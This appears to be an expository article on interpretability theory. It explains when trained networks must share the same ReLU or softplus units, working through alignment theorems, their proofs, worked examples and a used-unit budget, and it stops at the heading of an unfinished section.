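# When shared behaviour forces the same neurons, channels and gates to recur across trained networks

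## What does it mean for a neuron or gate to recur in another network?

A neural network is a function built from many simple computing elements, often called neurons. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, until the outputs fit some task. It starts from random weights and usually goes through the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so training again with a different seed produces a network with different weights. The two networks tend to perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four near-copies of the image classifier AlexNet from different random starting points, and each labelled between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the validation images correctly.

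Networks that behave alike often do the job in roughly the same way. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review measurements showing similar internal activity in separately trained networks, even those with different starting points or architectures. In some studies the similarity extends to single neurons, though they warn that the amount of similarity depends on how one measures it. Theorists have recently asked whether particular neurons in one network must also exist in any other that behaves the same way. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved theorems of this kind for networks without redundant parts, where the answer depends on how much the task demands.

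Whether neurons recur across networks matters for interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its parts. A typical result there concerns one model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" with a probability of 0.91. The finding carries over to another model only if that model has counterparts of those neurons. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when researchers find a circuit (a small group of components that together do one job) in GPT-2 Small, they typically do not know whether GPT-2 Medium has it, or even GPT-2 Small trained from another seed.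 If the choice of neurons were wholly arbitrary, studying single neurons would reveal nothing that studying a random blend of neurons would not, according to *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026).

De Varda and colleagues also separate the claim that a neuron recurs in independently trained systems from the claim that it responds to something a person can name, such as sentiment or grammatical number. The two claims are often made together, but a neuron can recur without anyone being able to say what it is for, and the theorems concern only recurrence.

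### Layers, units and gates

A feedforward network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer below, forms weighted sums and adds constants (an affine map), then applies one fixed nonlinear function to each result separately. In Yamins and Nayebi's notation, layer $\ell$ computes

$$z_\ell(x) = W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}(x) + b_\ell, \qquad h_\ell(x) = \varphi(z_\ell(x)).$$

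Here $x$ is the network's input, $h_{\ell-1}$ is the output of the layer below, $W_\ell$ is a table of weights, $b_\ell$ is a list of constants called biases, and $\varphi$ is the nonlinear function. Each coordinate of the layer is a *unit*. A unit's *preactivation* is its entry in $z_\ell$, which is its value before $\varphi$ is applied.

In a fully connected layer, a unit is a neuron. Convolutional layers, common in image networks, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The grid of results from one set of weights is called a *channel*. Li and colleagues count a whole channel as one unit, and that convention is worth keeping.

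Two nonlinear functions carry most of the theory. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Softplus is a smooth relative of it:

$$\rho(t) = \max\{t, 0\}, \qquad \sigma(t) = \log(1 + e^t).$$

At $t = 3$, ReLU gives 3 and softplus gives about 3.05; at $t = -3$, they give 0 and about 0.05. The two differ most at $t = 0$, where ReLU has a sharp corner and softplus bends gently.

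That corner is the unit's *gate*. Take a ReLU unit with preactivation $z = x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$. On the input $(4, 1)$, $z = 4$ and the unit outputs 4. On $(0, 0)$, $z = -2$ and it outputs 0. The line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 2$ separates the inputs that switch the unit on from those that leave it off. In general, the gate of unit $j$ is the set where $z_j = 0$, which Yamins and Nayebi call the unit's trace. In the network's input space, the gate of a first-layer unit is flat, but nonlinearities in earlier layers can bend the gate of a deeper unit. Softplus units never switch off, so they have no gate in this sense and must be identified by their curvature.

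The word has another common use, and the two are easy to confuse. *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (2019) writes the output of a ReLU unit as a linear function multiplied by an on/off switch, and then generalises it by giving the switch weights of its own:

$$\rho(w \cdot x) = \mathbf{1}[w \cdot x \ge 0]\,(w \cdot x) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \mathbf{1}[u \cdot x \ge 0]\,(w \cdot x).$$

The ReLU unit on the left uses the same weights $w$ to set the signal and the threshold, while the unit on the right uses separate weights $u$ to determine whether the signal gets through. Many recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, contain gates with their own weights. These gates usually vary continuously between 0 and 1 rather than switching on or off. Many language models have a similar arrangement, and the "neurons" in Yavuz's experiments are gated activations of this kind.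 Below, "gate" alone means the ReLU threshold, and "multiplicative gate" means a separately weighted element that multiplies another signal.

A ReLU network is nonlinear only because of its gates. If every gate is held in its current state, the network computes an affine map. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses this to model a ReLU network as a linear network with pathways that switch on only for certain inputs. On a small classification task, the learning curves calculated for the faster of two such gated networks matched those of simulated ReLU networks.

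### Differences that never count

Some differences between two networks have no effect on anything either network does, and a sensible notion of recurrence has to ignore them.

Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Suppose the next layer computes $y = 3\rho(z_1) + 5\rho(z_2)$, where $\rho$ is ReLU. If $z = (2, 1)$, then $y = 6 + 5 = 11$. Swapping the two units with their weights gives $5 + 6$, still 11. The same is true for any nonlinear function $\rho$, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Unit 7 in one network therefore need not match unit 7 in another, so one has to search for its counterpart.

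The scale of a ReLU unit is another. Take a unit with preactivation 2 and outgoing weight 3, so that it contributes 6 to the next layer. Double its incoming weights and its bias, and the preactivation becomes 4; halve the outgoing weight to 1.5, and the contribution is again 6. At a preactivation of $-2$ the unit contributes 0 before the change and 0 after it. For any outgoing weight $v$ and any positive factor $\alpha$,

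$$\frac{v}{\alpha}\,\rho(\alpha z) = v\,\rho(z).$$

The gate also stays in the same place, because $2z$ is zero exactly where $z$ is. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) credits the reordering symmetry to Sussmann (1992) and the rescaling symmetry to Neyshabur and colleagues (2015).

Softplus units can't be rescaled this way. At a preactivation of 0, softplus outputs 0.693, so a unit with an outgoing weight of 3 contributes 2.08. Doubling the preactivation leaves it at 0, so halving the outgoing weight reduces the contribution to 1.04. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling also fails for sigmoid and tanh, since it works only when multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

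*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) identifies every invertible matrix $A$ that can be applied before the nonlinearity and undone after it without changing the network's function. This requires a second matrix $B$ with $\varphi(Az) = B\varphi(z)$ for all $z$. For a broad class of elementwise nonlinearities, $A$ can only reorder the units and scale each one separately, so it cannot blend different units. For ReLU the scalings must also be positive, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023).

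Networks with spare units can also change in other ways without changing their output. One can replace a unit with outgoing weight 3 with two identical copies with outgoing weights 1 and 2, or add a unit that the next layer ignores. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue such changes for networks with one hidden layer and show that all of them add, duplicate or scale features in the hidden activity. Yamins and Nayebi count each distinct coordinate once, however many duplicates it has.

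### Three levels of sameness

The loosest form of agreement between two networks is in their *outputs*. Two networks can give the same answers on a task and still differ on inputs outside it. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, where the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training produced six distinct solutions in two families that compute different functions. Networks that compute the same function can also differ internally. By adding spare units, Theiss and colleagues built networks whose outputs match on every possible input but whose hidden layers show nearly unrelated patterns of similarity between inputs.

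*Weak alignment* compares a layer of network A with a layer of network B. Yamins and Nayebi call the layers weakly equivalent if some affine map carries A's preactivations onto B's for every input $x$ in the task's set of inputs $\Omega$:

$$z^B_\ell(x) = E_\ell\big(z^A_\ell(x)\big) \quad \text{for all } x \in \Omega, \qquad E_\ell(z) = T_\ell z + a_\ell.$$

The *comparison map* $E_\ell$ must be injective: it never sends two different points to the same point, so no information in A's layer is lost. Apart from that, $T_\ell$ can be any matrix, so each unit of B may be a mixture of all the units of A.

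*Strong alignment* rules out the blending. It requires a one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of A's units with B's such that, after the comparison map, each B unit is a multiple of its partner:

$$(E_\ell z)_{\pi(j)} = \alpha_j z_j \quad \text{for every unit } j \text{ and every } z \text{ in A's layer on the task}.$$

For ReLU, $\alpha_j$ can be any nonzero number, and for softplus it must equal 1. If only some units have matches, Yamins and Nayebi report the fraction of units in A's layer that do, so complete strong alignment gives a score of 1.

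Suppose A's layer has preactivations $(z_1, z_2)$. A network with preactivations $(2z_2, z_1)$ is strongly aligned with it, because it has the same two units in a different order, with one doubled. A network with $(z_1 + z_2,\; z_1 - z_2)$ is only weakly aligned. Adding or subtracting its preactivations and then halving the result recovers $z_1$ and $z_2$ exactly, but neither of its units is a unit of A.

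The formula has no added constant because adding one would shift a ReLU unit's gate. For example, $z_j$ and $z_j + 1$ are zero in different places. The formula does allow a negative $\alpha_j$, although the rescaling symmetry works only for positive factors. A unit with preactivation $-z_j$ is on exactly where one with preactivation $z_j$ is off, so their activations look very different. But the two units share a gate, and their activations differ only by a linear term, since $\rho(z) - \rho(-z) = z$. In ReLU networks, strong alignment at a layer therefore guarantees that the gate recurs, though possibly with its on and off sides exchanged.

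### Why weak alignment looks too loose to identify units

Two layers can be weakly aligned regardless of what their networks have learned. In any network, trained or untrained, the preactivations of the first hidden layer are affine functions of the input. So if two networks each have two inputs and two first-layer units, with invertible weight matrices, those layers are weakly aligned.

Deeper in the stack the agreement is harder to get, but a purely linear layer shows how little it would say about units. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, consider a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$. Rotate the hidden layer with a matrix $O$, let the next layer's weights include the inverse rotation, and nothing changes:

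$$W_2\, O^{-1} O\, W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x.$$

The same algebra works for any invertible mixing, so a single unit in such a network could represent almost any combination of the original units. For example, suppose the next layer computes $y = 3z_1 + z_2$. If we replace the two units with their sum and difference, outgoing weights of 2 and 1 give the same output, because $2(z_1 + z_2) + (z_1 - z_2) = 3z_1 + z_2$.

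Once each unit has a ReLU, the original layer gives $y = 3\rho(z_1) + \rho(z_2)$, which is 3 at $z = (1, -1)$. The mixed layer has preactivations 0 and 2 at that point, so with weights 2 and 1 it gives 2. No other weights make the two layers agree on all inputs. Agreement at $(0, 0)$ rules out an added constant. Agreement at $(1, -1)$ then requires the second weight to be 1.5, and agreement at $(1, 0)$ requires the first to be 1.5 as well, but agreement at $(0, 1)$ requires the first weight to be 1.

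Brown and colleagues ran a version of this test on a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92 per cent accuracy. They applied a random rotation to the preactivations of one layer, froze the result and retrained all the layers above it, then repeated this layer by layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

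The particular units matter to the network that has them, but a second network need not have the same ones. Brown and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds did not converge on a common set. Yamins and Nayebi need agreement at two adjacent layers, one on each side of the nonlinearity, to get from weak to strong alignment.

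## Why does agreement on both sides of a nonlinearity force the units to match?

Suppose network A has a layer of two ReLU units whose preactivations are simply the inputs, $(x_1, x_2)$. Network B has the same pair turned clockwise by 45 degrees:

$$z^B = \left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}},\; \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

A rotation is an injective affine map, so the two layers are weakly aligned, though neither of B's units is a unit of A. This alignment generally fails once each network applies ReLU.

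| Input | A's outputs | B's preactivations | B's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, -1)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(-1.414,\ 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
| $(-1, -0.5)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(-1.061,\ 0.354)$ | $(0,\ 0.354)$ |

A's next layer receives $(0, 0)$ for both inputs, so its preactivations are the same for both, whatever its weights. B's next layer receives two different vectors, and its preactivations differ as long as it gives B's second unit a nonzero weight. A function can't give two different outputs for the same input, so no function of any kind maps A's next-layer preactivations to B's.

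In that example both of A's units are off, and ReLU has removed the difference between the inputs. But the mismatch also appears where A loses no information. The inputs $(1, 0.5)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 1.5)$ are evenly spaced, and A's units stay on for all three, so A's middle output is halfway between the other two. B's first unit outputs 1.061, 1.414 and 1.768, which are evenly spaced too, but its second outputs 0, 0 and 0.354. Affine maps preserve midpoints, so none can relate the two next layers here either. The mismatch arises because B's second unit switches on along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where A's layer has no corner.

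In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), adding a ReLU to a network's hidden layer gives that layer a *privileged basis*, meaning that its individual coordinates have a role that linear combinations of them do not. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem extends this to two networks. If the gates in both networks are used, and the networks agree exactly before and after the nonlinearity, they must have the same privileged coordinates.

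### The exact theorem

A unit that has no effect can't be identified, so the theorem counts only gates that the task uses. Yamins and Nayebi define use on a *task patch* $C$, a set of preactivation vectors that task inputs produce in A's layer. The patch must fill out a region of the flat space it lies in, so isolated points don't qualify. The gate of A's unit $j$ is the part of $C$ where $z_j = 0$. Pulling B's gates back through the comparison map puts them in the same space, so the gate of B's unit $i$ is the part of $C$ where $(E_\ell z)_i = 0$.

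A gate is *used* on $C$ under these conditions:

- The task crosses it. Along some stretch of the gate, every point has points of $C$ arbitrarily close by on the "on" side and on the "off" side.
- The next layer gives the unit some weight. The unit's outgoing weights, which form column $j$ of $W_{\ell+1}$, are not all zero.
- Part of the gate is private. On some open piece of it, no other counted unit in the same network has the same gate.

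Yamins and Nayebi show that a threshold failing any of these conditions is dispensable on the patch. If a unit has no outgoing weight, one can delete it. If the task never crosses the gate, the unit outputs either zero or an affine function on each connected part of the patch, so it adds no corner. If two units share a gate, one nonlinear term can replace both:

$$3\rho(g) + 5\rho(2g) = 13\rho(g), \qquad 3\rho(g) + 5\rho(-g) = 8\rho(g) - 5g.$$

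With outgoing weights of 3 and $-3$ on $g$ and $-g$, the corner disappears altogether and only the linear term $3g$ remains.

Now suppose that injective affine maps carry A's preactivations exactly onto B's at layer $\ell$ and at the layer above it, for every task input whose layer-$\ell$ preactivations lie in $C$:

$$z^B_\ell = E_\ell\big(z^A_\ell\big), \qquad z^B_{\ell+1} = E_{\ell+1}\big(z^A_{\ell+1}\big).$$

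Suppose also that the counted gates in both networks are used. The theorem then guarantees a one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that gives every used unit $j$ of A its own used unit $\pi(j)$ of B, with

$$(E_\ell z)_{\pi(j)} = \alpha_j z_j \quad \text{for every } z \in C, \qquad \alpha_j \neq 0.$$

The hypotheses allow $E_\ell$ to be any injective affine map, including one that mixes A's units together. Even so, each unit of B that is the partner of a used unit of A must be a single unit of A times a constant. The two networks may have different weights and widths, but B's layer must be at least as wide as A's for the map to be injective.

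### The ReLU proof

Write $\Phi(z) = W_{\ell+1}\rho(z) + b_{\ell+1}$ for the step from one layer's preactivations to the next. Starting from a point $z$ in A's layer, there are two routes to B's next layer. One can cross over to B with $E_\ell$ and then take B's step, or take A's step and then cross over with $E_{\ell+1}$. Exact agreement at both layers means that the routes end in the same place:

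$$\Phi^B(E_\ell z) = E_{\ell+1}\,\Phi^A(z) \quad \text{for every } z \in C.$$

The proof consists of finding the kinks on each side of this equation, meaning the places where the slope changes abruptly.

Near a point on the private piece of the gate of A's unit $j$, away from all the other gates, every other unit stays on or stays off, so everything except unit $j$ is affine. Let $v_j$ be the unit's outgoing weights, and suppose we cross the gate in a direction that raises $z_j$ at rate 1. Before the crossing, the unit adds nothing to the slope of the next layer's preactivations, and afterwards it adds $v_j$. For instance, a unit with outgoing weights $(3, -3)$ changes the slopes of two next-layer preactivations by 3 and $-3$. Since the gate is used, $v_j$ is not zero, so the slope does change at the gate.

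Mapping to B cannot remove the jump in slope. If $E_{\ell+1}(y) = Ty + a$, the constant $a$ has no effect on slopes, and the jump $v_j$ becomes $Tv_j$. An injective $T$ sends only zero to zero, so $Tv_j$ is still a nonzero jump. A map that is not injective could hide the unit. For example, adding the two next-layer preactivations would turn the jump $(3, -3)$ into 0.

The right side of the equation therefore has kinks along A's used gates and nowhere else, apart from thin sets where gates intersect. By the same reasoning, the left side has kinks along B's used gates, pulled back into A's coordinates. The two sides are the same function, so their kinks must coincide.

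Several of B's gates can cover one of A's gates between them only if at least one of them coincides with it along an open piece. In a two-dimensional layer the gates are straight lines, and a line that differs from A's gate meets it in at most one point, so finitely many such lines cannot cover a segment of it. In higher dimensions the same argument works with flat slices in place of lines. Because used gates have private pieces, only one of B's gates coincides with A's gate in this way, and two of A's units can't have the same partner.

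Two affine functions that are zero on the same flat boundary are multiples of each other. For example, if one is $x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$, the other must be $\alpha(x_1 + 2x_2 - 2)$ for some nonzero $\alpha$. So $(E_\ell z)_{\pi(j)} = \alpha_j z_j$ holds on the whole patch, even though the kinks gave information only at the gate.

That last step depends on the agreement at layer $\ell$. Under the comparison map, B's preactivations are affine functions of A's, so all the gates are flat in A's coordinates and a small piece of a gate determines the rest of it. In the network's input space, the gates of deeper units can bend, so sharing a piece of one wouldn't determine the unit elsewhere. The argument also needs the agreement at layer $\ell+1$, which makes the kinks comparable.

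The proof also shows, beyond what the theorem states, that the jumps must agree in size as well as location, which gives $|\alpha_j|\, v^B_{\pi(j)} = T v^A_j$. A matched unit therefore has the same outgoing weights as its partner, up to scale and the comparison map above. The argument also works in reverse, so every used unit of B has a partner in A, and the two layers have the same number of used units on the patch.

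In the 45-degree example, A's gates are the two coordinate axes and B's are the two diagonals, so the two sets meet only at the origin. No choice of weights in the next layers could make the networks agree while both use their gates.

### An earlier version for all inputs

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* has a closely related matrix result. ReLU allows reorderings and positive scalings, while the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, allows only reorderings. A bell-shaped activation allows reorderings with sign flips, since it has the same value at $t$ and $-t$.

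If the next-layer weights in both networks are invertible, removing them from the two-route equation leaves something close to the condition $\varphi(Az) = B\varphi(z)$ behind that result. The theorem of Yamins and Nayebi goes further, because it requires the networks to agree only on a patch of task inputs and allows the next layer to be much narrower than the one below it. Even a single next-layer unit is enough if it has a nonzero weight on every counted unit, because each gate then puts a kink in the next-layer unit's preactivation.

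*On the Symmetries* also includes a rotation test like that of Brown and colleagues, with a control. In some runs the researchers rotated one layer at random, froze it and retrained the layers above. In the control runs they instead randomly reordered the layer's units and rescaled them by positive factors. The control networks lost significantly less accuracy, so later layers adapt better to scrambling that doesn't mix the units.

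### The softplus proof

Softplus has no corner, so the proof has to find something else to track. Every softplus unit whose preactivation varies is curved, and the pattern of curvature identifies it. Write $g_j$ for the preactivation of unit $j$ as a function on the patch, and $v_j$ for its outgoing weights. After deleting units with no outgoing weight and folding constant ones into the bias, Yamins and Nayebi call the layer used if no two of its preactivations are equal or opposite and if no group $S$ of its units has

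$$\sum_{j \in S} v_j\, g_j = \text{constant on } C.$$

They call this last requirement sign-noncancellation, and its purpose appears only at the end of the proof.

The two-route equation now equates two sums of softplus terms. One sum contains A's units, with their outgoing weights carried over to B's next layer, and the other contains B's units:

$$b + \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(g_j) = \tilde b + \sum_i \tilde v_i\,\sigma(\tilde g_i).$$

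The aim is to show that the two lists of terms are identical. Along a straight line through the patch, each preactivation is a linear function $st + r$ of the distance $t$, with its own slope $s$ and offset $r$. On almost every such line, no unit looks constant and no two different units look alike. Because softplus is analytic, a strong form of smoothness that ReLU lacks, agreement on a short stretch of the line implies agreement along all of it, even far beyond the task's inputs.

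Next, differentiate twice. The constants vanish, and each unit turns into a bump:

$$\sum_j v_j s_j^2\,\eta(s_j t + r_j) = \sum_i \tilde v_i \tilde s_i^2\,\eta(\tilde s_i t + \tilde r_i), \qquad \eta(t) = \frac{1}{4\cosh^2(t/2)}.$$

Each unit's bump is centred at $t = -r/s$, where its preactivation is zero, and its width is proportional to $1/|s|$. Each side is a sum of overlapping bumps, and the two sums are equal. It isn't obvious that two different sets of bumps could never add up to the same curve.

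A Fourier transform settles this by splitting each bump into waves of different frequencies. Narrow bumps contain more high-frequency wave than wide ones. For a unit with slope $s$, the strength at a high frequency $\omega$ is roughly

$$2\pi\omega\, e^{-\pi\omega/|s|}$$

times its outgoing weights. Compare two units with slopes 2 and 1 and equal outgoing weights. At frequency 3 the steeper unit is about 111 times as strong, and at frequency 6 about 12,000 times. Far enough up the spectrum, only the steepest units on either side make any difference.

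Several units may tie for steepest, but bumps in different places produce waves with different phases. Those phases cancel when averaged over a long range of frequencies, so the two sides must agree separately at each position. A and B each have at most one unit at any position, since the definition of use excludes equal and opposite preactivations. Each steepest unit of A therefore has exactly one partner in B, with the same bump and the same outgoing weights. Subtracting these pairs from both sides and repeating the argument with the next steepest units matches all the rest. Because the line avoids accidental coincidences, preactivations that agree along it agree on the whole patch.

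One ambiguity is left. The bump $\eta$ is symmetrical, so $g$ and $-g$ produce the same curvature, and a partner might be a mirror image. To rule this out, the proof goes back to the original sums. Since $\sigma(t) - \sigma(-t) = t$, a group $S$ of mirrored units would leave behind the linear terms $\sum_{j \in S} v_j g_j$, and the two sums could agree only if those terms added up to a constant. Sign-noncancellation excludes exactly that. No unit is mirrored, and

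$$(E_\ell z)_{\pi(j)} = z_j \quad \text{for every } z \in C.$$

### Why ReLU matches have a free scale

The curvature bumps also explain why ReLU units match only up to scale. Doubling a softplus unit's preactivation makes its curvature bump four times as high and half as wide. Changing the outgoing weight can correct the height but not the width, so the unit's slope can still be determined. A ReLU unit's curvature is a spike of zero width at the gate. The spike's strength is the product of $|\alpha|$ and the outgoing weight, so the two can't be determined separately.

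The sign of $\alpha$ needs a separate explanation. Theiss and colleagues trace ReLU's kink to its $\tfrac{1}{2}|z|$ term, which is the same for $z$ and $-z$. A mirrored unit therefore has the right kink but a linear error, which is usually detectable. Suppose A has preactivations $(x_1, x_2)$ and B has $(x_2, -x_1)$, a rotation by 90 degrees. The gates coincide. But at $(-1, -1)$ and $(-2, -1)$ both of A's units output 0, while B's second unit outputs 1 and then 2, so the next layers disagree.

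Several mirrored units can cancel each other's errors, however. Give A three units and let its next layer compute the left side of

$$\rho(x_1) + \rho(x_2) + \rho(-x_1 - x_2) = \rho(-x_1) + \rho(-x_2) + \rho(x_1 + x_2),$$

and let B compute the right side. At $(1, 2)$ both give 3, and at $(1, -2)$ both give 2. The equation holds everywhere because the linear errors are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_1 - x_2$, which sum to zero. The three gates are different lines, all of them used, and every $\alpha_j$ is $-1$. For ReLU the theorem has to permit negative scales because such pairs of networks exist.

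Softplus satisfies the same identity, so replacing $\rho$ with $\sigma$ in that equation leaves it true. Only the sign-noncancellation assumption excludes this example from the softplus theorem. The exact match for softplus therefore depends on both the shape of the function, which fixes the size of $\alpha$, and this extra assumption, which fixes its sign. Adding the assumption to the ReLU theorem would make all its scales positive too.

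### How demanding is exact agreement?

For networks with one hidden layer, the premises can hold with almost no extra assumptions. Two first layers of equal width are weakly aligned whenever neither loses any information about the input, and two networks that compute the same function agree at the output. The theorem then implies that the units they use match.

However, the outputs must agree throughout a region. For the XOR networks of Theiss and colleagues, getting all four answers right didn't determine the networks' outputs on other inputs or where their gates lie.

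A finite sample can also make weak alignment look exact when the networks have nothing in common. An affine map from a layer with 1,000 units can send 1,001 points in general position anywhere, so on that many images it would fit any two networks perfectly. One has to fit the map on some images and test it on others, and even a good test result is evidence of exact agreement rather than proof.

Nothing guarantees agreement in deeper layers, so it has to be tested. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained AlexNet-like networks with softplus units from different seeds. They recorded the networks' responses to 10,000 ImageNet images, fitted linear maps from one network to another on 80 per cent of the images and tested the maps on the rest. The maps predicted preactivations well at every layer. Predictions after the nonlinearity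 were only moderately accurate, especially in the middle layers, but they improved again at the next layer's preactivations. The theorem's premise therefore held approximately on both sides of each nonlinearity.

The dip in between is a problem for the conclusion, because matched softplus units have equal preactivations and therefore equal outputs. If most units in these networks had exact partners, a linear map would work as well after the nonlinearity as before it. The random noise that the networks add to their activations doesn't explain the dip, because predictions were substantially better when Thobani and colleagues undid the softplus, applied a linear map and then reapplied the softplus. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did little better. Pairing up individual units predicted the responses poorly.

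Yamins and Nayebi interpret the dip as a sign that the gates are in use, because idle gates could not make the two networks differ. But gates that were in use and matched could not make them differ either. The more natural reading is that the best maps between these networks still blend units, either because the small errors in the preactivations were large enough to matter or because many of the units do not count as used. The exact theorem cannot be used to decide between these explanations, since it does not apply to a pair of networks with any error, however small.

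### What happens to unused units

"Unused" here describes a gate, and a unit can be essential even if its gate is unused. Suppose the task's inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between $-1$ and 1. A has preactivations $(x_1 + 10,\; x_2 + 10)$, and B has $(x_1 + x_2 + 10,\; x_1 - x_2 + 10)$. All four units are always on, so ReLU passes every value through unchanged. With outgoing weights 3 and 1 in A, 2 and 1 in B, and suitable biases, both next layers compute $3x_1 + x_2$. The networks agree exactly on both sides of the nonlinearity and have no unit in common, yet deleting any one of the units would change the output. The theorem does not apply because no gate ever switches on this task. If the inputs ranged from $-20$ to 20, all four gates would switch and the networks would no longer agree.

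Groups of units also don't have to match if their contributions cancel. For example, two copies of a unit with outgoing weights 4 and $-4$ cancel completely, so their gate can be anywhere. Theiss and colleagues include such groups in their catalogue of function-preserving changes. For ReLU, they call a gate essential if the outgoing weights of all the units that share it, corrected for scale, do not sum to zero. After any change in the catalogue, at least one unit still has each essential gate, though its on and off sides may be exchanged. Everything else in the layer can vary, and a wider layer has room for more of it.

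Theiss and colleagues use this freedom to argue against the contravariance principle, the idea that as a task becomes more demanding, the networks that solve it become fewer and more alike. They argue that if networks grow along with their tasks, the range of possible implementations need not shrink. This is a sound objection to any claim about the whole layer, but the exact theorem still holds, because the used units must have partners however many extra units there are. Extra units only make the used ones a smaller share of the layer, and Yamins and Nayebi's guarantee about that share depends on the minimum number of used units a network needs to solve the task.

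## How does the task set the fraction of units that must recur?

The contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks leave less room for different solutions, began in neuroscience. Researchers had found that networks trained only to classify photographs predict the activity of neurons in the primate visual system. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argued that this happens because recognising objects in real scenes is so demanding that evolution and training could produce only a few workable designs.

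Cao and Yamins, who named the principle, illustrate it with two tasks. Many different networks could tell two geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer could sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. Someone who wants a network that resembles a brain should therefore start with the difficult, realistic task, because a simplified version allows many very different solutions. In a footnote, they add that networks can also be constrained by keeping the simple task and shrinking the network until it is only just large enough to perform it.

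Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A harder task therefore can't have more solutions, which they admit is a tautology. The definition doesn't rank classifying photographs against transcribing speech, because neither task's solutions solve the other. It also doesn't measure how much two networks differ, and a smaller set of solutions isn't necessarily more uniform. Suppose an easy task has eleven solutions, ten of them nearly identical and one very different. If a harder task keeps the different one and only one of the ten, it has fewer solutions, but they are less alike on average.

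*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) extends the principle to networks that learn many tasks at once. The definition fits this case well, because a network that performs ten tasks also performs any three of them. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) identifies task diversity as the key factor in convergence, and in the experiments of *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), training on several tasks aligned representations. But these arguments concern whole representations, and a claim about single units requires a countable quantity.

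### The used-unit budget

Yamins and Nayebi count used units. Fix an architecture, a layer $\ell$ and a loss $\varepsilon$, where the loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on the task. The *used-unit budget* is the smallest number of used units with which the layer can do its part:

$$m_\ell(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \text{some network with at most } k \text{ used units in layer } \ell \text{ has loss} \le \varepsilon\}.$$

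If no network of that architecture reaches the loss, $m$ is infinite.

Requiring a lower loss either raises the budget or leaves it unchanged. For example, suppose a network with one hidden layer has to approximate $x^2$ for inputs between $-1$ and 1, and the loss is its largest error. Each used gate puts one corner in the network's output, so the output is a chain of straight segments. The best chain of $n$ segments has an error of $1/(2n^2)$. An error of 0.005 therefore requires ten segments and nine gates, so $m(0.005) = 9$. An error of 0.00005 requires 100 segments and 99 gates, so $m(0.00005) = 99$.

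The budget agrees with Cao and Yamins's ranking. If every solution to task A also solves task B on the same inputs, the network that solves A most economically solves B too, so B's budget can't be larger than A's. Unlike their definition, the budget also gives a number for tasks that aren't nested.

The bound on matching units follows in two steps. Suppose network A has $d$ units in the layer and reaches loss $\varepsilon$. By the definition of a minimum, it has at least $m$ used units. If A and B meet the conditions of the exact theorem, each of those units has its own partner in B. Hence

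$$\text{fraction of A's units matched} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{used units in A}}{d} \;\ge\; \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d}.$$

If A's layer has 512 units and the budget is 128, at least a quarter of A's units must recur in B. The same 128 matches might be only an eighth of B's layer if it has 1,024 units.

### An example in which exactly half the units match

Let the task be to compute $|x|$ for inputs between $-1$ and 1. Network A has preactivations $(x,\, x+2)$ and network B has $(x,\, -x)$. With suitable outgoing weights, both get it exactly right:

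$$|x| = 2\rho(x) - \rho(x+2) + 2 = \rho(x) + \rho(-x).$$

At $x = -0.5$, for instance, A computes $0 - 1.5 + 2 = 0.5$ and B computes $0 + 0.5$. The layers are weakly aligned, since B's first preactivation equals A's first and B's second equals 2 minus A's second. The outputs are identical, so the networks agree before and after the nonlinearity.

A's second unit would switch at $x = -2$, which is outside the task's input range, so its gate is unused. B's two units share the gate at zero, and shared gates count once. Each network therefore has one used gate.

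A network needs at least one used gate for this task, because without one its output would be a straight line. If the inputs are spread evenly and the loss is the mean squared error, the best straight line is the constant $\tfrac12$, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{12}$. The budget is therefore 1 for any loss below $\tfrac{1}{12}$ and 0 otherwise.

So $m/d = \tfrac12$, and exactly half of A's units recur in B. A's first unit is the same as B's first unit. A's second unit, $x+2$, is not a multiple of $x$ or $-x$, so it has no partner in B, although A would fail without it. Therefore, no better bound in terms of $m$ and $d$ alone could hold for every pair of networks.

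### Does the budget measure difficulty?

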